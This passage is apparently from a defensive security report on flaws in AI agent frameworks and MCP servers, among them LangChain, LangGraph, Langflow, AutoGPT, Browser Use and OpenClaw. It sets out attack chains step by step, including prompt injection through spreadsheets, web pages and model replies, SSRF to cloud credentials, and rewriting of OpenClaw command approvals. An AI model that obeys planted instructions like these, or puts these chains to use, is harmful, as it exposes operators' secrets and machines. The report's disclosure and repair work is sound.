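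Padilla's evidence is weaker in another case, where a server called epwforge would fetch any address it received. A request for the internal address where Amazon's cloud service provides credentials took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison address. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the credentials. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a connection that timed out could cause a similar delay, and Padilla deliberately retrieved no data that would show whether the connection succeeded.

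### What the 91.8% figure means

Of the 414 servers that Padilla tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. With OAuth, a separate service checks the user and issues a limited token, so the server never handles the user's password. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. Tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) needed no credential at all in the one run that counted such servers.

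Even as a measure of OAuth use, the 91.8% does not apply to MCP servers in general. Padilla excluded servers that demanded a login at first contact, which are the ones most likely to use OAuth. The confirmed servers were also only about 3% of the more than 21,000 that the scanning company Censys had counted in May. They included only servers that happened to be visible and responsive, so they weren't a random sample.

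Some MCP servers are meant to be public and deliberately require no login. For example, a company might offer anonymous search of its product manuals, just as it publishes them on its website. Padilla doesn't separate these servers from those exposed by accident. A public server's functions need to be safe for strangers to use. The server can reasonably let anyone search, but it must not run any of the search text as a database command.

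Shell access is harder to justify. Padilla counts 687 tools that appeared from their names and descriptions to run operating system commands without asking for a credential, though one server can offer many tools. The study's conclusion suggests that hundreds of servers offer such access, but each run that recorded severity rated between 17 and 41 servers "critical", which Padilla equates with unauthenticated shell execution. Even the smaller number is worrying, because each such server gives strangers a way to control the machine it runs on.

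The 68 flaws should not be read as a rate either. Padilla attributes them to the 414 servers but also describes the advisories as the product of about ten weeks of work, while the four runs took ten days. One person did the manual checks, and the programs' false alarm rate is unknown. The set of servers was also changing quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 had disappeared three days later. Padilla warns that a server that disappears has not necessarily been fixed, because the same code may return at another address.

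### Should a login be the default?

Padilla argues that so many servers lack authentication because of how MCP developed. Its designers first planned for local servers, where the operating system separates one user's programs from another's. Network connections came later, and the standard starter tool produces a network server with no login. Hosting platforms such as Vercel and Hugging Face Spaces then immediately give that server a public address. A developer can therefore expose an experiment to strangers without deciding to.

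Padilla proposes reversing the default, so that the software kits for MCP would turn on OAuth for every network server. A developer who intentionally wanted a public server without a login would have to disable OAuth explicitly, which would leave a visible setting that a reviewer could question. Padilla compares the present situation to that of Elasticsearch and Redis, two database systems that originally accepted network connections without a login and later required a large clean-up.

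OAuth is mainly a burden for people who are only experimenting, because it needs a separate service to issue tokens. For them, the program could default to a simpler setup in which it listens only on 127.0.0.1, creates a random token when it first starts, and refuses to listen on other interfaces until the operator has set up a login. Langflow's automatic login instead gives a token to anyone who requests one.

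Requiring a login by default would have helped protect Langflow's code checker and made its file upload harder to attack. It would not have stopped the attack on public flows, because that endpoint had to be open and the flaw was in what it accepted. Developers therefore need to review both the login and every function available without it.

Safer default settings protect new servers more readily than existing ones. Many MCP server developers are individuals with no security contact, and Padilla found that some had abandoned code that was still running in public. For these cases, Padilla suggests that hosting platforms scan for servers that let anyone run shell commands without logging in, and warn the operator before the server goes public.

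## How does untrusted text become running code?

A login limits who can send text to an agent framework, but a permitted user, a web page or the model itself can still supply text that the framework handles dangerously. Many frameworks pass such text to an interpreter, a component that carries out the operations its input describes. Python's `exec()` and a database's query engine are both interpreters. A deserializer works similarly, because its input determines which objects it creates.

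Injection flaws arise because the interpreter receives a single block of input with no record of who wrote which part. The program therefore has to separate data from instructions before passing them to the interpreter.

### One query written two ways

Suppose an agent stores notes in a database and lets users search them by author. This Python program runs the same search in two ways:

```python
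author = "O'Brien"

# Joining strings
db.execute("SELECT title FROM notes WHERE author = '" + author + "'")

# Using a bound parameter
db.execute("SELECT title FROM notes WHERE author = ?", (author,))
```

In the first version, Python joins the pieces and sends the database one string. SQL, the language of database queries, uses apostrophes to mark where a text value begins and ends. The database reads the author's name as `O` and tries to interpret `Brien` as part of the query, which causes an error. Someone who knows SQL could instead type a "name" that ends the value early and adds a valid condition of their own, an attack called SQL injection.

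The second version puts a question mark where the name belongs and sends the name separately, as a bound parameter. The database works out the structure of the query without looking at the name, so it treats the apostrophe as part of the surname and the search returns O'Brien's notes.

A bound parameter can replace a value, but not a table name, a column name or a sort direction. If users can choose one of these, the program should check their choice against a list of permitted options. Parameters are also little help when the model writes the whole query, as in the seven database cases that Ma and colleagues found, because no part of the query is trustworthy. Developers can instead connect the agent through a database account with read-only access to certain tables, although the agent then can't correct records for its users.

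### Formulas and code written by the model

Early language models were poor at arithmetic, so LangChain's LLMMathChain prompted the model to turn a question into Python code and ran the code with `exec()`. In versions up to 0.0.131, anyone who could influence the question could therefore run code on the machine (CVE-2023-29374). LangChain later replaced Python with NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions, and users lost little because arithmetic doesn't require opening files or starting programs.

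Answering questions about a table takes a wider range of operations, so TableChatAgent, a component of the agent library Langroid, has the model write an expression in pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Langroid then evaluated the expression as code. *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in TableChatAgent* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025) gives this flaw, CVE-2025-46724, a severity score of 9.8. The Langroid example in Ma and colleagues' study is CVE-2025-46725, so an operator searching for one should look up both.

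Langroid's developers kept the evaluator and added a filter to block dangerous expressions before evaluation. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25481*, a security company's record of the next flaw, describes how attackers could bypass the filter. When one of the checking functions found invalid input, it returned "false" instead of raising the error that would have stopped the evaluation. The filter also left some of Python's internal attributes accessible, so an attacker could chain them with permitted table operations to reach Python's general-purpose evaluator. Version 0.59.32 fixed the flaw.

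A third flaw involved Langroid's `full_eval` setting. When it was on, Langroid tried to contain the model's code by giving the evaluator an empty list of local variables. But Python also keeps a list of global names and adds its built-in functions to that list unless the program prevents it, so the containment failed, as Averlon's *CVE-2026-54769* explains. The record gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and lists 0.65.2 as the first safe version.

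The repeated failures suggest that filtering is a poor way to make a general-purpose language safe. Python objects are linked in many ways, and the filter has to block every route from a harmless object to a dangerous function. NumExpr's task is much narrower, because a calculator can reject everything except numbers, operators and a few named functions.

### The warning that Langflow's users never saw

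Langflow's CSV Agent lets people ask questions about a spreadsheet file, using a LangChain function that gives the model a Python interpreter. The function is off until a developer sets `allow_dangerous_code` to true. LangChain warns on its *create_pandas_dataframe_agent* reference page that the interpreter needs a specially sandboxed environment.

Langflow's developers hard-coded the option to true in the component, so it was on for everyone and no setting could turn it off (CVE-2026-27966). LangChain's warning reached Langflow's developers but not the people running Langflow, who had no reason to know that adding the CSV Agent to a workflow also added a Python interpreter.

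A chat message formatted as a request for the Python tool was enough to run a command on the server in a demonstration from PyPA Advisory Database's *Langflow has Remote Code Execution in CSV Agent* (2026), a record kept by the group behind Python's packaging tools. LangChain's function also puts the table's first rows into the prompt by default, so an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet might work too. The attacker would then only have to get the victim to load the file, and would not need access to the chat.

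NVD's *CVE-2026-27966* lists versions before 1.8.0 as vulnerable. Version 1.8.0 still has the public-flow flaw described earlier, so operators should install a much later release.

### From a history search to code on the server

LangGraph is an extension of LangChain for agents that keep their state between steps. A component called a checkpointer saves each step to a database so the agent can resume later or show its history. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, shows how an attacker could combine two flaws in this component to run code on the server.

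The attack worked only if an application's developers hosted LangGraph themselves, used the checkpointer for SQLite (a small database that stores its data in a file), and let users search an agent's history through the function `get_state_history()` with their own filters. A filter consists of keys and values. For example, the key "source" with the value "input" finds the steps that began with a user's input.

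The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker sends a history search with a crafted key. LangGraph used bound parameters for the values but joined the keys directly into the SQL query (CVE-2025-67644).
2. The crafted key ends the expression around it and adds a second query. This query returns an invented row, and the attacker chooses what each column contains.
3. The database returns the invented row along with any real results. LangGraph treats it as a saved checkpoint, although it was never in the database.
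4. LangGraph deserializes the checkpoint in the invented row. The data is in msgpack, a compact binary format that LangGraph had extended to store Python objects. An entry could name a module, a function and an argument, and the loader would import the module and call the function (CVE-2026-28277).
5. The function runs with the privileges of the server process.

Check Point says a compromised LangGraph server exposes everything the agent can use, including model API keys, customer records, conversation history and the internal network.

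LangChain fixed the SQL injection three weeks after Porat reported it, and that fix was enough to break the chain. A closely related flaw had appeared six weeks before the fix. GitHub Advisory Database's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint Filter Key SQL Injection POC for SqliteStore* (2025) describes this earlier flaw, which allowed injection through filter keys in LangGraph's SQLite store (CVE-2025-64104). Searching the project for the same pattern might have caught both.

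Porat also found that LangGraph's SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers inserted some numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into the text of queries. The code labelled these inputs as integers, but Python doesn't enforce such labels when a program runs, so they could contain text. LangChain changed these queries to use bound parameters as well.

### How serious was the LangGraph chain?

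LangChain's maintainers rated the two flaws separately, and neither rating describes the combined attack. *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025) gives the SQL injection a score of 7.3, which assumes that the attacker already has local access to the machine. However, the advisory's example of vulnerable code is a web endpoint. The score would rise to 8.5 if the flaw were treated as a network attack and everything else stayed the same.

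The maintainers also argue that people who can choose filter keys probably already have legitimate database access, so they may gain little from the flaw. This may be true of an internal tool, but a customer searching their own chat history shouldn't be able to read everyone else's. The argument also doesn't cover the second flaw, which lets an attacker get from the database to the server.

GitHub Advisory Database's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026) rates the second flaw as moderate. According to the advisory, an attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints, and the maintainers knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. Porat's attack does not need that access, because the invented row exists only in a query's results. The two accounts are compatible if "existing deployments" means servers with the SQL fix, which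 had been available for three months. On a server without that fix, the moderate rating was far too low.

### Which LangGraph versions are safe?

LangChain's hosting service, LangSmith Deployment, was not vulnerable to the chain because it runs on PostgreSQL and doesn't let customers substitute another checkpointer. For everyone else, exposure depends on the database and on what users can control.

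| Flaw | Affected deployments | What an attacker gains | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | Custom servers with the SQLite checkpointer and user-controlled filter keys | Their own queries on the checkpoint database | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Any that load checkpoints an attacker can alter or invent | Code execution | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
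| CVE-2026-27022 | JavaScript servers with the Redis checkpointer and user-controlled filters | Other users' saved conversations | @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |

Updating LangGraph doesn't by itself block the unsafe deserialization. As of March 2026, version 1.0.10 still rebuilt every type of object by default and only logged a warning about unfamiliar ones. To block them, an operator has to turn on strict mode by setting the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277*, the entry in the central CVE list, states that there is no known public patch. That conflicts with the advisory, but it fairly describes a server running the new version with the default setting.

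In strict mode, LangGraph only rebuilds objects whose types are on a short list of safe types, such as dates, decimal numbers and file paths. It adds any other types the agent needs, which it works out from the data structures the developer declared. Some checkpointers can't accept this list, in which case LangGraph logs a warning and may skip the check. A custom loading function can also bypass the check, so both cases need manual review.

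Porat's report also covers the Redis flaw, which is separate from the chain. The Redis search language uses a vertical bar to mean "or", and LangGraph inserted filter keys and values into searches without neutralising such symbols. A search restricted to one user's conversation could therefore become a search for that conversation or any other. GitHub Advisory Database's *RediSearch Query Injection in @langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis* (2026) says the flaw gives access to other users' data but does not claim that it allows code execution. Porat gives the package name without its JavaScript prefix, so a team could easily check its Python packages and miss the vulnerable service.

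### Model output that passes for a trusted object

LangChain saves objects such as messages and prompt templates as dictionaries, which are sets of named fields. A field named `lc` marks a dictionary as a LangChain object. When the loader finds this marker, it rebuilds the object that the other fields describe.

Like the apostrophe in O'Brien's name, a field named `lc` has a special meaning in the format but can also appear in ordinary data. The functions that save data, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, should have marked such data as plain, but they stored it unchanged. The loader then could not distinguish it from a real LangChain object (CVE-2025-68664).

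GitHub Advisory Database's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) identifies the model's replies as the most common attack route. Besides text, a reply contains structured fields such as `response_metadata`, and an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model produce a marked dictionary in one of them. LangChain would save the reply during an ordinary operation, such as streaming events to a log, and later load it again. An application could therefore be attacked even if it never accepts files from strangers, because the dangerous data is in its own saved output.

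The clearest consequence is that an attacker could steal secrets. One kind of marked dictionary stands for a secret, and by default the loader replaced it with the value of whichever environment variable it named. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and they often hold API keys. If the application then showed the loaded data to the attacker, it would reveal the key.

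Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, found a way to steal secrets without seeing any reply. LangChain's loader created objects only from approved packages, but one approved class sent a web request as soon as the loader created it. The attacker could choose the address and have a secret included in the request.

The evidence for code execution is weaker. The loader could create prompt templates written in Jinja2, a language that can run Python when a program fills in the template. Cyata found no way to make the loader itself fill in a template, so code could run only if the application did so later. The severity score of 9.3 mainly reflects the exposure of secrets.

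The advisory lists twelve affected uses, including message history, several caches and the older version of LangChain's event streaming. Moving to the newer version avoids that last one. Cyata advises against relying on a quick code review to rule out the rest and recommends updating `langchain-core` to 0.3.81 or 1.2.5. LangChain's JavaScript version had a similar flaw (CVE-2025-68665), which OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) lists as fixed in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the JavaScript core package.

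LangChain's main fix wraps any plain dictionary that contains `lc` when saving it, so the loader returns it as ordinary data. This protects only data saved after the update, so LangChain also made the loader stricter. The stricter loader reduces the harm from hostile data already in a cache or from another source.

### What each repair breaks

The best fix depends on how much freedom the feature needs. A search box doesn't need to let users write SQL, but an agent that analyses spreadsheets may need to run code.

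| Case | Repair | What users may lose |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph's SQLite filters | Bind the values and check the keys | Filters whose keys contain unusual punctuation |
| LangGraph's Redis filters | Escape special characters | Filters that used search operators on purpose |
| LangChain's LLMMathChain | Use a parser for numerical expressions only | Answers that need general Python code |
| LangGraph's checkpoints | Rebuild only permitted types | Saved objects of unlisted types |
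| LangChain's saved objects | Escape the marker and restrict the loader | Automatic loading of custom classes, Jinja2 templates and secrets |
| Langflow's CSV Agent | Turn off the Python interpreter by default | Spreadsheet analysis, until someone turns it on |

Bound parameters rarely inconvenience users, and they fix bugs caused by apostrophes in names like O'Brien. Escaping adds a character that makes the interpreter treat the next one literally. Users rarely notice it either, but it is easier to get wrong. LangGraph's escaping function for Redis has to handle 29 different characters, and leaving one out could reopen the flaw. LangGraph's maintainers also recommend limiting users to a short list of filter keys, which would have prevented much of the trouble in SQLite too.

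Lists of permitted types are more disruptive because an agent may have saved objects that the new list excludes. If LangGraph blocks part of a checkpoint in strict mode, an agent that stopped halfway through a task may not resume correctly. An operator can prepare by loading copies of trusted checkpoints in the default mode and noting which types appear in the warnings. The developer can then add the types the application needs to the list before turning on strict mode.

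LangChain's stricter loader also requires preparation, because by default it now accepts only classes from LangChain's core package, and developers have to list their own explicitly. By default, it also no longer reads secrets from environment variables, and it blocks Jinja2 templates. Developers can reverse each change with an argument to the loading function, which makes upgrading easier but restores some of the original risk. LangChain's maintainers advise allowing Jinja2 only for data the developer trusts, and the same caution makes sense for secrets.

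Removing the interpreter offers the strongest protection but also removes the most functionality. LangChain's spreadsheet function can't work without Python, so setting `allow_dangerous_code` to false disables it entirely. For Langflow, the PyPA advisory recommends leaving the option off by default and adding a visible switch. The switch would at least show users what they are turning on, but anyone who uses it still needs a sandbox.

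A safer design is to give the model a few fixed functions, such as one that averages a column and one that selects rows by date. The model then supplies only the column name or the dates, which the program can check. But users can no longer ask questions that the developer didn't anticipate, and many want to. Langflow's *Code Agents* documentation describes newer components, still in beta, that write and run Python to solve complex tasks.

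Developers who keep LangChain's original function have another reason to isolate it, because new flaws in it may never be fixed. The function belongs to the `langchain-experimental` package, which is no longer maintained, according to LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe integration* page.

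## Why do checks on web addresses and file paths fail?

An agent without a Python interpreter may still fetch web pages and open files. Frameworks usually check the web address or file path first, but the check fails when the address or path looks harmless but leads somewhere private. An attacker can cause this by writing it in an unexpected form, or by changing where it leads after the check.

### A page request from inside the network

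Suppose a company runs an agent on a rented cloud server and gives it a tool that fetches web pages. The model supplies an address, and the server sends the request from inside the company's network.

The agent's request can reach the cloud provider's metadata service as well as internal pages and databases. On the large cloud platforms, this service has the address 169.254.169.254 and answers only requests from the virtual machine itself. Programs on the machine use it to get temporary credentials for storage, databases and other cloud services. If an attacker uses server-side request forgery (SSRF) to make the agent fetch the right page from this service, the reply may contain those credentials.

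The attacker may be a user who types the address into a chat, or someone who hides an instruction in a web page. In both cases, the model can repeat the reply from that address in the chat or send it elsewhere with another tool call. An attacker who never sees the reply may still learn something from how long it takes. Response time was the only evidence in Padilla's test of the epwforge server.

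Cloud providers have made the theft harder. Amazon's newer metadata service requires a token, which a program must get with a different type of web request from the one used to fetch pages. Google and Microsoft require a special header. A tool that only fetches pages can't meet either requirement, but some machines still accept Amazon's older method, and a tool that lets the model choose the request type and headers can meet all of these requirements.

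*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, classes SSRF as a traditional web vulnerability and recommends secure coding practices such as input validation. The classification is fair, since SSRF is much older than language models. But validating the input isn't enough, because the same address can lead to different places at different times.

### Four flaws in AutoGPT's web requests

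AutoGPT is a platform for building agents that run continuously. Its developers wrapped a popular Python library for web requests to stop agents from reaching local addresses. Researchers still found four flaws in how AutoGPT made requests, and records of these flaws appeared in March and April 2025.

One flaw came from reading the same address twice. A web address can have this general form, although most addresses leave out the user name, password and port:

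```
https://user:password@host:port/path
```

AutoGPT used one library to find the host when it checked a web address and another when it sent the request. According to GCVE's *SSRF Check Bypass in Requests Utility in significant-gravitas/autogpt* (2025), an attacker could write an address in which the two libraries found different hosts, so the check approved a public site while the request went to the server itself.

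MITRE's *CVE-2025-22603* describes another flaw, in which AutoGPT's component for sending web requests did not restrict IPv6 addresses, the longer format used alongside four-part IPv4 addresses. An attacker could therefore reach any internal service that used IPv6.

The same IPv4 address can be written in several ways. Many programs accept `127.1` as a short form of 127.0.0.1, and they may also accept `2130706433`, the same address as a single number. IPv6 adds `::ffff:127.0.0.1`, which wraps the IPv4 address in the newer format. A filter that searches for the text "127.0.0.1" misses the first two, and one that handles only IPv4 may miss the last. Suwansathit and colleagues count seven advisories in their February data in which an address got past OpenClaw's SSRF filter. The causes included wrapped addresses, reserved ranges missing from the filter, and ISATAP, an old scheme that also places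 an IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one.

The rebinding flaw (CVE-2025-31490) was harder to see in the code. AutoGPT looked up the site's name, checked that the address was public, and then passed the name to the request library, which looked it up again. An attacker who owned the domain could give a public address for the check and a private one for the connection. NVD's *CVE-2025-31490* explains that the first answer can have a lifetime of zero, so the server does not store it. This technique is called DNS rebinding, and hostile websites also use it against visitors' browsers. GCVE's *AutoGPT allows SSRF due to DNS Rebinding in requests wrapper* (2025) scores the flaw at 7.5 and notes that a proof of concept exists.

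Redirects caused the remaining flaw. A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to fetch a different address. If the library follows redirects automatically, a permitted page can send the agent to a private address that the framework never checked. AutoGPT's developers had turned off automatic redirects and made the protective layer send a new request for each one. But the new request carried all the original headers, including login credentials and cookies, even if the redirect led to another site (CVE-2025-31491).

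For example, AutoGPT attaches a credential when it reads data from GitHub. A redirect from GitHub to an attacker's site would have sent the attacker that credential. The attack would have required a GitHub page that forwards visitors to any address, and the record gives only an invented example of such a page. OpenCVE's *AutoGPT allows leakage of cross-domain cookies and protected headers in requests redirect* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6. NVD first published the rebinding record with the description of the redirect flaw, so older copies of that record may describe the wrong flaw.

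### A user name that passed for a domain

The Browser Use library lets an agent operate a web browser. Its `allowed_domains` setting is supposed to restrict the agent to approved sites. Researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found a way around this restriction while reviewing the source code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025).

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18957* (2025) identifies the faulty line in Browser Use. To remove the port number, the code kept only the text before the first colon. That works for an ordinary address, where the colon comes after the host, but in an address with a user name and password, the first colon comes after the user name. An attacker could use an approved domain as the user name and put the real destination later in the address. Browser Use would then approve the user name, and the browser would go to the real destination. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300*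 (2026), this could expose services on the same machine and on internal networks.

Positive Technologies gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.3, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) gives it 4.0. The higher score assumes that the attacker can obtain confidential data from other systems, which depends on where the agent runs. A server inside a company network may expose much more than a laptop with no local services. Operators who rely on the list to contain a manipulated model should use the higher score.

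### A sound address check

A sound check follows the request all the way to the connection:

1. Parse the address once, and build the request from the parsed parts. Refuse anything except ordinary web addresses, and refuse any address that contains a user name or password.
2. If the operator has listed permitted sites, compare the complete host name with the list. It isn't enough to compare the ending, because `notexample.com` ends in `example.com`.
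3. Look up the name and collect every numeric address it returns, for both IPv4 and IPv6.
4. Refuse the request if any of these addresses is private or reserved for a special purpose. If an IPv6 address contains an IPv4 address, check that too.
5. Connect to one of the checked addresses without looking up the name again.
6. If the reply is a redirect, start again at step 1 with the new address. Drop the credentials if it leads to another site, and stop after a few redirects.

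Step 4 checks numeric addresses, so the notation no longer matters. It should reject loopback addresses, the ranges that home and office networks use, and the range beginning 169.254, which includes the metadata service. Rejecting every address that isn't public is safer than listing the dangerous ranges, because a developer may forget one. Python's standard library can classify addresses, but older versions get some ranges wrong, so developers should test it with the addresses they most need to block.

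Step 5 takes the most work because many web libraries accept only a name and look up the IP address themselves. Replacing the name in the web address with the IP address usually breaks connections to encrypted sites, because their certificates contain the name. The program has to connect to the IP address but use the name to verify the certificate and to tell the server which site it is requesting.

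| Flaw | Step that prevents it | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT: two libraries find different hosts (CVE-2025-0454) | 1 | 0.4.0 |
| AutoGPT: no filter for IPv6 (CVE-2025-22603) | 4 | Platform beta 0.4.2 |
| AutoGPT: the name resolves differently at the connection (CVE-2025-31490) | 5 | 0.6.1 |
| AutoGPT: credentials follow a redirect (CVE-2025-31491) | 6 | 0.6.1 |
| Browser Use: a user name passes for the domain (CVE-2025-47241) | 1 | 0.1.45 |

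The check also blocks some legitimate requests, such as those from a company's agent to an internal wiki. The operator can make an exception for that host and port. A general setting that permits private addresses would be easier to use, but it would also expose the metadata service and everything else on the network.

### What an outbound proxy adds

An outbound proxy is a separate program that makes web requests for the agent. The agent sends it the name of a site, and the proxy looks up the name, checks the resulting address and connects. Because the proxy does both the lookup and the connection, it can easily connect to the address it checked. Developers then maintain one check instead of one in every tool.

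A proxy is especially useful for an agent that uses a browser. When a browser opens a page, it also loads images, scripts and embedded pages from other addresses. The framework's code may check only the address the model supplied, but the proxy also receives the requests for these other addresses.

The proxy must apply step 4 itself, since a proxy that forwards everything gives no protection and may have wider network access than the agent. A firewall should also block direct connections from the agent, or code that ignores the proxy setting will bypass the check. Chrome and related browsers, for example, skip the proxy by default for loopback addresses and the address range that contains the metadata service.

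For encrypted sites, a proxy can normally read the site's name but not the page or the data sent to it. It can therefore block a request to an internal database, but it won't detect an agent posting a stolen file to a permitted site. Operators can also set wider limits on outgoing traffic before a patch exists.

### The same error in file paths

A file path can also lead somewhere other than its text suggests. The simplest case uses `../` to go up a folder, and many programs search for that sequence. A symbolic link, which is a folder entry that points to another location, can redirect a path without `../` because the operating system follows the link automatically.

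Suppose an agent may use only the folder `/srv/agent/files`, and this folder contains a link named `reports` that points to the owner's home folder. The path `/srv/agent/files/reports/notes.txt` begins with the permitted folder and contains nothing suspicious, so a check on its text approves it. The operating system then follows the link and opens a file in the home folder.

An attacker can deliver such a link in an archive, because archive formats can store links as well as files. In their February data, Suwansathit and colleagues count eight path traversal advisories among the 30 that concern OpenClaw's handling of files and processes. OpenClaw had checked that a path was inside the permitted folder before it resolved the links. The repair is to resolve them first, as in this Python example:

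```python
from pathlib import Path

base = Path("/srv/agent/files").resolve()
target = (base / name).resolve()

if not target.is_relative_to(base):
    raise PermissionError("Outside the permitted folder")
```

Here `resolve()` follows links and removes any `../`, so the comparison uses the real location. The last check compares whole folder names. A plain text comparison would accept `/srv/agent/files-old` because it starts with the same characters as the allowed folder's path. The same check in the component that writes files would have prevented Langflow's upload flaw.

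As with DNS rebinding, the destination can still change between the check and the use. If the agent can also run shell commands, one of them might replace a folder with a link just after the check. Linux's `openat2` system call can check that a path stays inside the permitted folder as it opens the file. Where that isn't practical, the program should keep its files in a folder that untrusted code cannot change.

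Rules that forbid certain folders also need to block every folder above them, because sharing a parent folder shares everything inside it. OpenClaw's developers did this in their rule for which folders a container may share with the host.

An attacker who can only read files may still find the agent's API keys. In March 2026, the security company Cyera reported a file-reading flaw in LangChain's core package.

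### OpenClaw's one-click token theft

OpenClaw had two flaws involving `gatewayUrl`, a setting that tells a program where to find the gateway. Reports often mix them up. The better known, CVE-2026-25253, was in the Control UI, a web page the owner uses to operate the agent.

The Control UI accepted `gatewayUrl` from the link that opened it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page connected as soon as it loaded, without checking the address, and sent the owner's stored gateway token. An attacker could put their own server's address in a link and, if the owner clicked it, use the token to connect to the owner's gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the same cause and adds that the page did not ask for confirmation.

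The flaw also affected gateways that listened only on 127.0.0.1, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection that carried the token. To use the token, the attacker still had to reach the gateway. A hostile page in the same browser could connect to it if the gateway didn't check the Origin header, which probably explains why Li and colleagues list the flaw as cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

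*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) also describes the stolen token, but attributes the flaw to a rule that let requests from 127.0.0.1 skip the login. The advisory doesn't mention such a rule. An operator who relied on the paper's explanation might require a login for local connections and assume that the problem was solved. The attack would still work, since the attacker logs in with a valid token.

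Zheng and colleagues also present the flaw as having already led to incidents. CISA's assessment of 3 February 2026, in GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), records only a proof of concept, although it rates the technical impact as total. Attackers may have exploited the flaw later, but the assessment doesn't support the claim that they had done so by the time of disclosure.

Version 2026.1.29, which the developers released on 30 January, fixes the bug, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). An owner who may have opened a malicious link should also replace the gateway token, because updating doesn't revoke a stolen token.

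### From an unchecked address to new approval rules

The other `gatewayUrl` flaw was in the agent's tools, where the model could supply the address. Suwansathit and colleagues compared OpenClaw's code before and after several repairs, and from that worked out how an attacker could combine this flaw with another to run commands on the owner's machine.

| Step | What OpenClaw allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
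| Choose the address | The code that sends messages connected to any gateway address it received | For calls from the agent, OpenClaw ignores the supplied address and uses the configured one |
| Take the token | The gateway tool also accepted any address, and the connection included the gateway token | The tool accepts only the local gateway or the remote one in the configuration |
| Rewrite the approvals | A client with the token could ask the gateway to change the list of approved commands | The gateway refuses to pass on requests to read or change that list |

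After the last step, the attacker's program counts as approved. The next time the agent runs it, the program has the owner's full access to files and processes.

Suwansathit and colleagues call this a complete path to remote code execution without authentication. The attacker does start without credentials, but the attack still has two requirements. Something, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, must cause the agent to make the tool call. The attacker must also reach the gateway after stealing the token. If the gateway listens only on 127.0.0.1, the token is of little use without a route through the browser or another program on the machine.

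The study also cites the wrong advisories for the chain. It cites GHSA-g8p2 for the unchecked address in the tools, but that advisory covers the Control UI link. The fix the study describes belongs to OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), which gives the flaw a score of 7.6. OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) lists the same flaw under its CVE number. Version 2026.2.14 fixed it.

The advisory for the tool flaw describes much less serious consequences than the study does. According to the advisory, the connection usually fails, though an attacker who can see the outcome might use it to find services on the internal network. The advisory doesn't mention token theft, and it calls the flaw "not a drive-by issue" because normally only authenticated operators and trusted automation can make these calls. That restriction is less reassuring than it looks, because a hostile page can influence the calls that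 a trusted agent makes. Suwansathit and colleagues base their claim of token theft on how the gateway client works. The client sends the token while opening the connection, so their explanation is plausible.

The fix in OpenClaw 2026.2.14 is stricter than a general SSRF check. A page-fetching tool has to accept most of the public internet, but a gateway has only one or two legitimate addresses, so OpenClaw now accepts only those. It also rejects addresses that contain credentials or extra parts.

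For the last step, the study cites GHSA-gv46, which is about a related but different flaw. GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026) describes how a client with a valid token could add a field to its request saying that the owner had already approved the command. The program on the owner's machine accepted this claim, so the client did not need to rewrite the approval list (CVE-2026-28466). The maintainers rated this flaw critical.

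Version 2026.2.14 fixed that flaw too. The gateway now removes approval fields written by a client, and adds its own only if it finds a matching approval record for the same request and device. It also forwards only a fixed list of fields, so a client can't pass new ones through. Operators who can't update can block the `system.run` command at the gateway, which stops all remote commands.

Updating to 2026.1.29 therefore blocked the link attack but left the two flaws that 2026.2.14 later fixed. An attacker with a token stolen in January could still have run commands on a connected machine if they could reach the gateway.

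A later advisory, OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), reports that the model could still change some of the operator's protected settings, for example through the separate settings of individual agents. Version 2026.4.20 extended the list of forbidden changes, and version 2026.4.23 later replaced that list.

In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described another function that could send gateway credentials to an address chosen by the model. This time the address had to be on the same machine, so the attack works only if a hostile program is already listening there. A loopback address identifies the machine that will receive the credentials but not the program, so the check also has to include the port.

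## Why do command filters and sandboxes fail?

Agents often need to run shell commands, for example to test a program or search a folder. Frameworks use command filters and sandboxes to make this safer. A command filter checks a command's text against a list of permitted or forbidden commands before it runs. A sandbox lets the command run but limits which files, processes and network addresses it can reach. Filters fail when the shell interprets the text differently than the filter does, while sandboxes often fail because they are misconfigured.

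### How a filter approves the wrong command

The shell interprets a command and starts the programs it names. It first rewrites the command's text, for example by removing quotation marks, replacing variables with their values, and running nested commands to insert their output. A filter checks the text before these changes, so it can approve one command while the shell runs another.

If an operator turns on OpenClaw's optional filter, OpenClaw can ask for approval only when a command doesn't match the permitted list. Suwansathit and colleagues studied three flaws in this filter that the developers patched between 22 and 24 February 2026.

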